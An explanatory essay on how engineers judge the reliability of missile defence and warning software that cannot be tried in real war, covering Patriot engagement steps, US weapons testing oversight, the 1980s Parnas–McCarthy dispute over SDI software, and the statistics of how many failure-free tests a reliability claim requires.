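# Judging the reliability of military and warning software that has never been used in a real war or crisis

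## What the software does and why it cannot be tried in real use

Air and missile defences, nuclear attack warning networks, public alert systems and autonomous weapons all depend on software that has to work on occasions nobody can schedule. Some of this software has been used in combat. Some of it, including the software for the interceptors that guard the United States against intercontinental missiles, has never been used against a real attack. In both cases, someone has to judge beforehand how likely the software is to work. Engineers call each occasion on which the software must act a demand. They want to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the software fails when a demand occurs.

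### One engagement, step by step

Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted air defence system, is a good first example because an old field manual for it is now public. The manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (U.S. Army, 1987), is not a guide to current practice and was written mostly with aircraft in mind. But it describes much the same order of events as Bath's *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020) does for a modern warship.

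A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, and a control station in a shelter on the back of a truck. The control station is the only part with people in it during a battle. When a hostile object comes into range, the engagement runs like this:

1. Detect. The radar searches a set volume of sky. Its antenna does not rotate; a computer steers the beam electronically, and software separates echoes from noise.
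2. Track. Software joins successive echoes into a track, which holds everything the system knows about one object: where it is, how fast it is moving, what kind of thing it is and, if possible, whose it is. Each track should match one physical object. When objects fly close together, or the radar looks at them too seldom, the software can join the wrong echoes.
3. Identify. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment asks an aircraft for a coded reply to show that it is friendly. Stored rules, which the US Navy calls "doctrine", set out what further evidence settles the matter. Patriot's labels in 1987 included "true friend", "assumed friend", "unknown" and "hostile", and either the software or the crew could assign them.
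4. Assign an interceptor. Software ranks the targets, works out when a missile could leave and where it would meet its target, and selects a launcher.
5. Fire. In automatic mode the software selects and engages targets while the operators watch, ready to override it. In semiautomatic mode the operators choose the target and give the order. The launcher then runs its own countdown and the radar picks up the missile in flight. Near the target, the missile receives radar energy reflected off it and sends its readings to the ground. The computer there works out a correction and sends it back, again and again until the intercept. No person takes part in that loop.
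6. Assess. The battery evaluates and records the result, which bears on whether to shoot again.

People can intervene at identification, at assignment and at the order to fire, and earlier when they write the rules. They cannot easily correct the software's first two steps. An operator can veto a shot at a track on the screen but cannot order one at a missile that the software never turned into a track. If a track has the wrong speed or label, the operator has to judge it using that wrong information.

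### Two ways to fail

A missile defence system can fail to act and let a missile through, or act when it should not and shoot down a friendly aircraft. Similarly, a warning system can miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

When software has to separate threatening objects from harmless ones, adjusting it to miss fewer threats also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that it scores every object for its resemblance to a missile. Harmless objects score 0 on average and missiles score 3, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With the alarm set at a score of 2, the system misses about 16% of missiles and reacts to about 2.3% of harmless objects. With the alarm set at 1, the percentages swap. The lower setting catches more missiles, but there are many harmless objects, and for every thousand of them it produces about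 159 false alarms, compared with 23 at the higher setting.

Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, which can come from a sharper sensor, a second sensor of another kind, or more looks at the same object. Bath notes that a track grows more accurate, and the target's identity more certain, as the target approaches and the radar collects more measurements. But waiting for those measurements leaves less time to intercept, and a system that waits too long fails in the first way.

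A single reliability figure cannot describe a system that can both miss real attacks and engage targets that are not hostile. A test programme that presents only hostile targets may measure missed attacks rather well without measuring wrongful engagements at all.

### Faults in the design

Much of what engineers know about reliability comes from things that wear out. Copies of the same bearing or seal fail at different times, so a sample of used parts gives a fair idea of when the rest will fail, and a spare protects against a breakdown. The 1987 Patriot battery kept one of its two generators in reserve for this reason. It also had built-in tests that checked the radar and launchers for broken parts.

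All software faults are mistakes in the design or the code. Hardware can have design faults too, but unlike software, it can also wear out. A software fault is present from the first day and in every copy, so a second computer running the same program gives no protection. An input that makes the first computer fail will make the second fail too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault or wrong assumption defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. A check for broken parts will not find the fault, because no part has broken.

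Such a fault can sit unnoticed for years because it shows itself only under certain inputs, or under a certain combination of them: an unusual number of tracks, say, together with a late message and a computer that has run for days without a restart. Failures look random only because the inputs vary. That makes the probability of failure on demand a fact about two things together, the program and the demands it meets. Engineers describe the second with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of demand a system will meet in real use and how often each occurs. If kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all demands, and the software fails on a fraction *q*ᵢ of that kind, then

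probability of failure on demand = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + …

In another invented case, 99 of every 100 attacks are simple, and the software fails against one in a thousand of those. The remaining attack uses radar jamming, and the software fails against half of that kind. Overall, it fails against 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 of attacks, or about 0.6%. If the enemy notices that jamming works and uses it in six attacks out of ten, the same program fails against 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.5 of attacks, or about 30%.

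### Why nobody can arrange the real thing

As that example shows, the main obstacle is that the enemy largely determines a weapon's operational profile and has every reason to look for inputs the designers did not consider. The maker of a telephone exchange can record a month of calls and test against them, but there is no such record of the next war, and there is no record at all of a nuclear attack on a country with missile defences.

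Live tests only partly make up for the lack of real use. DOT&E is the Pentagon office that judges weapon tests independently of the programmes. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" because of range safety, security, cost and logistics. Modern weapons, both American and foreign, can reach far beyond the airspace over the test ranges. In December 2024 the office rejected the master test plan of the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops most American missile defences, because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. Since 2021 the office has also warned that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the MDA develops targets to imitate them.

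Safety rules can prevent a test from being completed. In FTX-39, the target went off course soon after launch, and range safety destroyed it before the radar of THAAD, another Army missile defence system, had picked it up. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* records the outcome as a "no-test". Secrecy also limits testing, since other countries can watch a launch over the open sea and a military may prefer not to show them its best equipment in use.

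If a fault appears in a real war or crisis, there may be no time to fix it. A short-range ballistic missile arrives within minutes. Even in a war that lasts weeks, the fix can come too late. In 1991, corrected Patriot software reached a base in Saudi Arabia the day after a missile killed 28 American soldiers there.

### The substitutes for real use

Testers instead use substitutes that range roughly from the cheapest to the most realistic. In one of these, the hardware-in-the-loop test, the real computers and software receive simulated sensor signals. The examples below all come from DOT&E's account of American missile defence in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard defence system, which also has versions on land.

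| Kind of test | Example | What stays artificial |
|---|---|---|
| All-digital simulation | Simulated Aegis engagements of ballistic and hypersonic missiles, September 2025 | Everything except, in some cases, the program code itself |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Ground test of homeland defence with new functions of a long-range radar, August 2025 | The sensor signals, so the threat behaves as its modellers expect |
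| Distributed ground test | Fielded equipment and laboratory equipment working together, October 2024 | The threat, though much of the equipment is what crews would use in war |
| Live tracking test | Aegis tracking a real manoeuvring hypersonic target, March 2025 | The shot, which a computer simulates |
| Live intercept | First missile defence test from Guam, which hit a medium-range target, December 2024 | The target, the date and the flight path, all of which the testers choose |
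| Exercise | Two destroyers firing at ballistic targets alongside NATO forces, May 2025 | The attack, which follows a plan |
| Combat | The 12-day war between Iran and Israel, June 2025 | Nothing, but nobody can control the conditions or repeat the event |

Readers of a press release can easily miss whether a live test fired real missiles or simulated ones. Patriot took part in both kinds of test in 2018, according to DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability (PAC)-3*. In one it fired at two ballistic targets and destroyed them. In the other, FTX-35, it tracked a live target and engaged it with two simulated missiles. FTX-35 was a fair trial of detection, tracking and communication with THAAD, but everything after the order to fire, including the guidance loop, was only simulated.

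Even a real intercept can be an easy test. DOT&E complains that the MDA often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. A success then shows that the capability works under that day's conditions, which is useful to know, but it is a small sample from a scenario the testers wrote.

DOT&E has found the MDA's analysis of recent fighting highly valuable, but combat records have limits as evidence. Patriot has defended Ukraine against Russian attacks, yet DOT&E cannot assess how well because it does not have access to the Army's data. Part of a combat record also stops applying when the software is updated, since the new version may have faults that the one used in combat did not. The MDA has kept changing THAAD's software in response to real events, and DOT&E advises that these updates undergo their own operational testing.

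### Who tests and who decides

Verification means checking that software or a simulation meets its specification. Validation means checking that a system does what its users need or, for a simulation, that it matches reality closely enough for a stated purpose. Software can pass verification and fail validation if its specification contains wrong assumptions about the enemy.

The Pentagon has built its test system around the same division. According to the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, developmental testing, in which engineers compare a system with its requirements, corresponds to verification. Operational testing, in which the system's ordinary users try the whole system under conditions as close to combat as possible, corresponds to validation. Contractors and programme offices do most of the developmental testing, while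 separate test agencies in the armed services run the operational testing. Those agencies also handle accreditation, the official decision that a simulation may serve as evidence for a stated purpose. The guidance in DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation* required that Pentagon office to review the accreditation plans first.

That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves test plans, observes some of the tests, and reports its own judgement to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. It does not usually run the tests itself. Other officials decide whether to buy, produce or field a weapon, though the law requires operational testing before mass production. Congress created the office in 1983. The scandals behind the vote included rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from Senator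 Warren's office (2026).

DOT&E's verdicts suggest that the final stage of testing finds many problems that earlier stages miss or leave unfixed. Over fiscal years 2016 to 2024, DOT&E judged 89 of 167 systems operationally effective, just over half. In 2025 it reviewed the testing behind 26 evaluations and found the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E that cut its authorised civilian posts to 30. The senator's letter puts the earlier number at 126, while a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds up to 89. The table shows 45 by January 2026. The list of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The cuts also abolished the directorate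 that covered missile defence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although a new unit for space gained staff. GAO's auditors warned of a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but they did not identify a case where this had happened.

The work is now harder for outsiders to follow. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which contain much of the public evidence on how American missile defences perform in tests. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security. In mid-August the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the addresses, and it has published copies.

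## The dispute over whether such software can be trusted at all

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) aimed to build a shield of satellites, radars and interceptors against Soviet missiles. Software would have to manage the battle. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990), that software might face thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys within about 30 minutes.

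In 1985 the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) convened a panel to work out what the initiative's software would require. One of its members, the computer scientist David Parnas, resigned on 28 June. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons in eight short essays. He had consulted widely for the military and spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, so he was not a habitual opponent of weapons work.

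### Parnas's argument

Put together, the essays make an argument in five steps:

1. Large programs become reliable through correction after realistic use. Programmers do not expect a new program to be right. They test and correct it, and managers release it once new errors turn up slowly enough. Corrections then continue in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that held the computers.
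2. The shield's software could have no such use. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the attack it was meant to stop.
3. Nobody could know its targets and conditions in advance. Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about the enemy's, such as how often to take a measurement and what to filter out as noise. The enemy could change some of the facts behind them on the day. Nor could anyone predict which computers and communication links would survive, or how much work they would have to do.
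4. A battle would leave no time to correct the software, since it would be over in an hour or so.
5. So nobody could justifiably trust it. The country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that the project had succeeded.

The last step follows only if no other evidence, such as milder tests, can substitute for realistic use. Parnas thought engineers could learn much less from such tests about software than about physical structures. If a bridge holds 80 tonnes without much bending, engineers can predict fairly well how it will behave under 81, because a small change in load causes a small change in behaviour. With software, a small change in load can cause a sudden failure. For example, a program with room in memory for 1,000 tracks may handle all 1,000 perfectly and crash when one more is added.

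Another possible approach is to specify exactly what the software should do in every case and check the program against that specification by simulation or mathematical proof. The third step rules this out, because a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and here nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one.

Henry Spencer's *Re: Predicting system reliability* (1991), a post to an online forum on computer risks, makes a good objection to demands for worst-case testing. Nobody tests an airliner in the worst conceivable turbulence or a building in the worst wind of the century, and no system built for nuclear war has ever been through one. Spencer thought such demands were often disguised calls to cancel the project, and that the useful question was how to extrapolate from milder tests. He was right that everybody extrapolates, but extrapolation works best for airliners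 and buildings, and his own example suggests it works less well for software. At one processor manufacturer, a sudden nightly surge of work exposed a fault that occurred only if a signal arrived within a window of about a hundred nanoseconds. The faulty code was already in wide use, and ordinary loads had not revealed the problem.

### "It will fail" and "we cannot know that it will work"

Some critics said that the software would fail. Anthony Ralston, whom John McCarthy quotes in a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), said that SDI's software problems "doom it to failure". Parnas's premises support a different claim, that nobody could have good grounds beforehand for believing that the software would work, even if it were entirely correct. Parnas (1986) made the same point in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, saying that the software would never earn trust because actual use could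 not verify its correctness.

He sometimes went beyond the weaker claim. In his introduction he referred to systems that "cannot be built", and he wrote that he could not do the job himself even with all the resources he wanted. That may have been a sound professional judgement, but it needs more support than the five steps provide, because an untested program may still work.

How much the difference matters depends on what the shield is for. A country that plans to give up its own nuclear missiles has to know that its shield works, and Parnas argued that an untrustworthy SDI would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence. For the first stage, SDIO aimed only to make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out. Uncertainty about whether the shield works then helps the defender, since an attacker cannot test the shield either. It helps less if the attacker has found a decoy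 that fools the sensors and the defender does not know it.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, drafted several replies between July and December 1985. In a letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. Across the drafts he made four main points:

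- No law of computer science says that a program cannot be reliable unless someone has tested it in war. Many programs already contain parts for emergencies too dangerous to stage.
- Programmers can simulate battles that are more complex and more stressful than a real attack, and can prove parts of a program correct.
- AT&T's telephone switching software had 50 million lines of code, against an estimate of 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI, and it "worked well from the moment it was put into operation".
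- The shield need not be perfect to deter an attack, and the enemy's devices for getting through it would also depend on software that is hard to debug.

The point about laws is correct and answers Ralston, but it does not answer Parnas, who argued from experience of how programs become reliable and never claimed to have a theorem.

Harsher simulations are useful, but they test the software only against difficulties that somebody has thought of. A simulated attack can have twice as many missiles as any real one, yet it cannot include a decoy that nobody on the project imagined. The software's owners learn something definite if it fails in simulation, whereas a pass shows only that it can handle the kinds of attack they imagined.

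McCarthy also weakened his case in a working draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He dismissed the critics' estimates of the program's size on the grounds that the requirements were "completely unknown", since nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons. But in the same draft he gave a determined effort "excellent chances of success", a forecast that also had no basis if the requirements were unknown.

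By December McCarthy had become more careful. A later draft, also called *Statement on SDI* (1985), grants that the critics had pointed out real difficulties and objects only that they were too quick to call these insuperable. McCarthy proposed a survey of how often software had caused failures in earlier large systems. He thought hardware had caused far more of them, though he admitted that this impression came from reading newspapers. The survey would have been worth doing, but it could not have settled the dispute, because the space programmes he had in mind were able to fly their systems repeatedly.

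### A different shield instead of better programming

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) in December of that year. The panel concluded that the shield's software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", but it agreed with much of what Parnas had said. The panel said that the software would contain errors, that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and that simulation could replace testing "largely (but not completely)". It also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen were unlikely to succeed, because the contractors had designed the weapons and sensors first and treated the software as something to add later.

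The Eastport Study Group proposed simplifying the software by changing the design of the shield. In a centralised design, computers combine all the sensor data into one picture of the battle and assign targets so that no two weapons fire at the same missile. The group preferred small battle groups of sensors and weapons, each choosing targets mainly from what its own sensors detected. Two battle groups would then sometimes fire at the same missile. A preliminary analysis suggested that this would take only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination during the boost phase, while the missiles' engines were still burning. The design would also confine an error to the battle group where it occurred, and engineers could test one battle group to infer how the whole shield would perform.

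The panel borrowed that inference from nuclear missile testing. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

The optimists' best idea depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shield has 50 groups and each has a one in ten chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, about five groups fail and 45 keep fighting. If all 50 run the same program and fail because of a single fault in it, every group works in nine attacks out of ten and every group fails in the tenth. Tests of one group against many kinds of attack would show 90% success in both cases.

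The Eastport Study Group saw part of this problem and suggested using different makers, with different hardware and software. It also called for research into whether separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes. Even if they do not, the teams would all have to rely on much the same intelligence about Soviet decoys.

The shield would also still need some coordination. While warheads coasted through space, it would have to choose which ones to attack so that too many did not converge on one area. The panel admitted that this function would be hard to test directly.

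### The finding of 1988

Congress had meanwhile asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether the software was feasible. The study's advisers included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel. The agency's *SDI* (1988) concluded there was a "significant probability" (one "large enough to take seriously") that the shield would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It counted a fall of 90% or more in performance as catastrophic, a threshold the agency called arbitrary. By that definition, a shield built to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it let at least 9,000 through.

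It put no number on the probability because it found no accepted way to measure how dependable such software would be. Its finding falls between the two claims in the dispute, since it goes further than saying that nobody could know but does not predict failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* was less careful and reported that the system "likely" would fail.

The agency was not persuaded that decentralisation solved the problem. It noted that nobody had made the analysis behind the 20% figure available. It also argued that a design in which groups exchange a little tracking data is nearly as hard to build as one in which they exchange a lot, because both need about the same procedures for sending data reliably. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a reply from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, restated the case for decentralising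 and compared a centralised network to a string of Christmas lights that all go out together.

SDIO officials answered that adequate testing would be possible, and that the military had fielded the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either as a complete system. Those precedents show that officials had been willing to accept the risk, but they are not evidence that the systems would have worked. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Aegis had so far operated only in tests and simulations.

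### Is the telephone network a fair comparison?

Like McCarthy, Solomon Buchsbaum cited AT&T. Buchsbaum, a senior executive at the company's Bell Laboratories, told a Senate hearing that the public telephone network was the most applicable comparison for SDI. Engineers who designed and maintained Bell's switching systems disagreed. In a letter to Congress that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. The software had about one error per thousand lines at that point.

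McCarthy and the engineers could both be right. At one error per thousand lines, a program of 50 million lines would start work with some 50,000 errors. (One of McCarthy's drafts instead puts the size at about 10 million lines.) A telephone network can work well despite such errors. A caller whose call drops can dial again. If a switching centre fails, the company can route calls around it while engineers repair the software. If a new switch does badly, the company can put the old one back.

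The Office of Technology Assessment compared the telephone network and SDI on seven characteristics of dependable software. The telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked the five in this table, and the other two, a simple design and a disciplined development process, could not be judged because no design existed yet.

| Characteristic | Telephone network | SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive use | About a century of experience | None before a nuclear war |
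| Predictable conditions | Engineers can measure the traffic and choose many of the signals | Nuclear effects and enemy countermeasures stay uncertain until the day |
| Cheap failures | A few callers have trouble, or calls take another route | Warheads reach their targets |
| Stable requirements | Yes | Soviet decisions could force changes at any time |
| Well-understood predecessors | Each system is a small change from the last | Only for the last part of a missile's flight |

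The telephone network also had no enemy trying to bring it down, because people who attack such systems usually want to use them for their own ends.

The comparison therefore shows that size alone does not make software unusable. It gives very little evidence about whether a new system would work in its first battle, because the network's reliability came from advantages that SDI could not have.

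Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s, is a closer match. It was also never used in battle, and its live tests used a trial version against one or two missiles at a time.

### How the premises have held up

The United States never built the full shield, so no event has settled the argument. The premises have fared differently.

The claim that software becomes reliable through use has held up well, though experience with closely related software also counts. The Office of Technology Assessment describes NASA programs of 50,000 to 125,000 lines that worked out which way a spacecraft was pointing. Each had to be ready before launch and work when needed. The developers could be confident in them because they reused much of an earlier program that had already flown. Parnas would probably have agreed, since he wrote that good design needs broad experience with similar systems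 and that SDI had none. The problems that emerge late in American weapon testing and the repeated changes to THAAD's software also suggest that software becomes reliable through use.

The claim that no realistic use is possible has weakened for regional defences such as Patriot, which have now been used against real missiles. It still holds for a defence against a large nuclear attack, although running such a system every day in peacetime does test whether it avoids reacting when there is no attack. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson noted that nuclear command systems had produced a few false alarms in 50 years and that none had led to a loss. She credited "very conservative engineering". That record is evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the same systems would perform under attack.

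The lack of time to correct software errors is decisive in a nuclear exchange that lasts an hour. It matters less in a war that lasts several weeks, although the 1991 fix to the Patriot missile software still came too late.

Parnas's doubts that designers can know the enemy in advance have weakened less than his other objections. Designers can predict ballistic flight, because its laws are the same for everyone, but they cannot predict decoys, jamming and new kinds of missile in the same way. The MDA's test targets still lag behind the real threats. Golden Dome, the national missile shield the United States is planning, faces the same difficulty.

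Parnas overstated his conclusion by ruling out "any confidence". His premises rule out only the high confidence that a country would need before giving up its own deterrent. Tests of parts, simulations and experience with related systems all provide some evidence, and they need to establish much less for a limited defence against a few missiles of a familiar type than for SDI. The confidence that a given set of tests justifies can partly be calculated, and the number of tests needed rises quickly as the claim gets stronger.

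## Stating a reliability claim and counting the tests it needs

To work out how much confidence a set of tests justifies, engineers need a claim that a test could refute. "The software works" is too vague. For an air defence battery, the claim might be that the software lets a missile through in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks, provided that each attack involves one to four short-range ballistic missiles and no jamming, and that the battery has been running for no more than 24 hours. The testers would also state how sure they want to be, say 95%.

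That wording specifies which demands count, what a failure is, how probable failure may be and how much confidence the tests must give. Changing any of these changes the answer. Here each demand is a whole attack rather than a single missile. If software misses each missile with a probability of 1%, independently, then an attack by 20 missiles gets at least one through about 18% of the time. Counting each missile as a separate test would also exaggerate the evidence, since the same radar and computer handle every missile in an attack, and all of them may trigger the same fault. Separate claims are needed for jamming, for a battery that has run for a week and for shots at friendly aircraft, because this claim covers none of them.

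A probability of failure on demand suits software that acts only when something happens. Software that has to behave correctly all the time needs a failure rate per hour. Some equipment needs both. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the example of a household fuse, which has to let current through continuously and break the circuit when there is too much. A missile warning system is similar, and engineers can express its missed attacks as a probability per demand and its false alarms as a rate per hour.

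The two measures can give very different figures for the same program. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software that reads its sensors ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. For the probability of failure over the whole flight to be one in a billion, the software can fail on only about one input in 360 trillion.

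### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the software fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and the testers draw each test at random from the operational profile. The software passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, two with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that last number is very small, software with failure probability *p* would hardly ever have produced such a clean run. Software with a higher failure probability would have produced it even less often. So *n* tests without a failure support a failure probability below *p* with confidence *C* when

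(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in a thousand, testers need the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is 2,995 tests, all without failure. For a maximum failure probability *p*, they need about 3/*p* failure-free tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
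|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence costs about half as many tests again, while a claim ten times stronger costs ten times as many.

The rule also gives the highest failure probability still compatible with *n* passes in a row, which is 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*). The evaluation of the F-35 fighter included 64 simulated trials. If a system passed that many tests in a row, the bound at 95% confidence would be about 4.6%, or one failure in 22 demands. Testers could not use this result to tell perfect software from software that fails once in 30 demands, because the flawed software would also pass all 64 tests about 11% of the time.

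If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, its chance of running *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*rT*). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* therefore takes about 3/*r* hours without a failure. Showing that a warning system raises a false alarm less than once in ten years takes about 30 years without one. Showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 342 years.

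Here, 95% confidence means that software with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 demands, the claimed limit, would pass all 2,995 tests only one time in 20. Even software ten times more reliable, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, would fail at least one of the tests about 26% of the time.

### What one failure does to the count

If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need more tests, because they have to make it unlikely that bad software fails either never or once. The condition becomes

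(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per use is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 tests if none fail, and 4,742 if one does. After 64 tests, the 95% upper bound on that probability is 4.6% with no failures and 7.2% with one.

This works only if the software stays unchanged after the failure. Normally the programmers find the fault and correct it, so the tests already passed were run on an earlier version of the program. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, describe the practice for nuclear plants, where engineers correct the software and restart the tests from scratch. A failure on test 2,900 therefore requires 2,995 more tests.

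Restarting the tests for each new version gives unreliable software more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a team produces ten versions, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 demands, and tests each one 2,995 times. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. Anyone judging a final run without failures should ask how many earlier runs ended in failure.

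### How far the answer depends on prior belief

Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as better than a 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the claim. Most people want this figure, but the rule for failure-free tests does not provide it by itself. Calculating it requires Bayes' rule and a prior, which is how probable the assessor thought each possible failure probability was before the tests. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight on each possible value *x* by (1 − *x*)ⁿ, the chance that software with that failure probability passes all *n* tests, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

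In one convenient family of priors, the chance that the failure probability exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)ᵇ. After *n* passes it becomes (1 − *x*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ, so *b* acts like the number of passed tests that the assessor credits to the software before testing starts. Setting *b* to 1 makes every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. An assessor who has seen similar systems do well might set *b* to 1,000. Each assessor is 95% sure that the failure probability is below the value given in the table.

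| Prior | Before testing | After 64 passes | After 2,995 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion (*b* = 1) | 95% | 4.5% | 0.10% |
| Confident (*b* = 1,000) | 0.30% | 0.28% | 0.075% |

An assessor with no prior opinion gets almost the same answer from the Bayesian method as from the earlier rule. The confident assessor's figure of 0.28% after 64 tests comes almost entirely from the prior. After 2,995 tests, the two assessors' figures are nearly the same. The prior therefore matters most when there are few tests, as is usual with live missile intercepts, and anyone who quotes a Bayesian figure for such a system should state the prior.

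Few assessors can honestly supply a full prior distribution, which states how likely they think each possible level of reliability is. Conservative Bayesian methods require only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and use the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a method that combines test results with evidence that the software may have no faults.

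Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the software has no fault that matters, and makes no assumption about the other 50%. The software then passes 64 tests. The worst assumption about the other 50% is that the software has a fault that makes it fail on about one demand in 50, because a larger fault would probably have shown up in the tests and a smaller one would do less harm. Under that assumption, the chance that the software fails on the next demand is about 0.43%, which is therefore the upper limit. If the assessor gives only a 10% chance that the software has no such fault, the limit rises to about 1.7%. If the assessor gives that no chance and adds no other belief, the limit stays at 100% however many tests the software passes.

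These methods protect against wishful thinking about the details of the prior, but the assessor still chooses the first number by judgement. If the assessor chose 50% and should have chosen 10%, the result is too optimistic by a factor of four.

### Why testing cannot support extreme claims

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether tests could ever establish the reliability that regulators expect of flight controls. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli did not think that using several independently written versions would solve the problem, because nobody could test for long enough to show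 that the versions fail independently.

In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) summarises their finding that a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only an even chance of running for the same number again. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the system's reliability, the chance that a system that has run *t* hours without failing will last another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. For a 95% chance, the failure-free record has to be 19 times as long as the period ahead. The formula for demands is almost the same. After 64 passes, the same assessor should give an 87% chance that the software handles the next ten demands and an even chance that it handles the next 65.

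Prior belief can add to *t*, as in the table above, but for an extreme claim it has to supply nearly all of *t*. If someone wants a 95% chance of 100 million hours without failure and can test for one year, the tests contribute about 9,000 of the 1.9 billion hours required, so they would convince only an assessor who already believed the claim.

Like Parnas's five steps, both results limit only what people can know before a system is used. Littlewood points out that some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable, and that recent airliners had been as reliable in service as was claimed in advance. Equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

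### Why reliability growth models do not escape the limit

Developers find and correct many faults in a new program, and counting only the tests since the last correction seems wasteful. Reliability growth models use the whole history by fitting a curve to the times between successive failures and extending it to estimate how reliable the program is now.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the first six bugs were found. They fitted a curve to the data and extended it to the one-in-a-billion target. On that curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume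 that the curves hold perfectly far beyond the range of the data.

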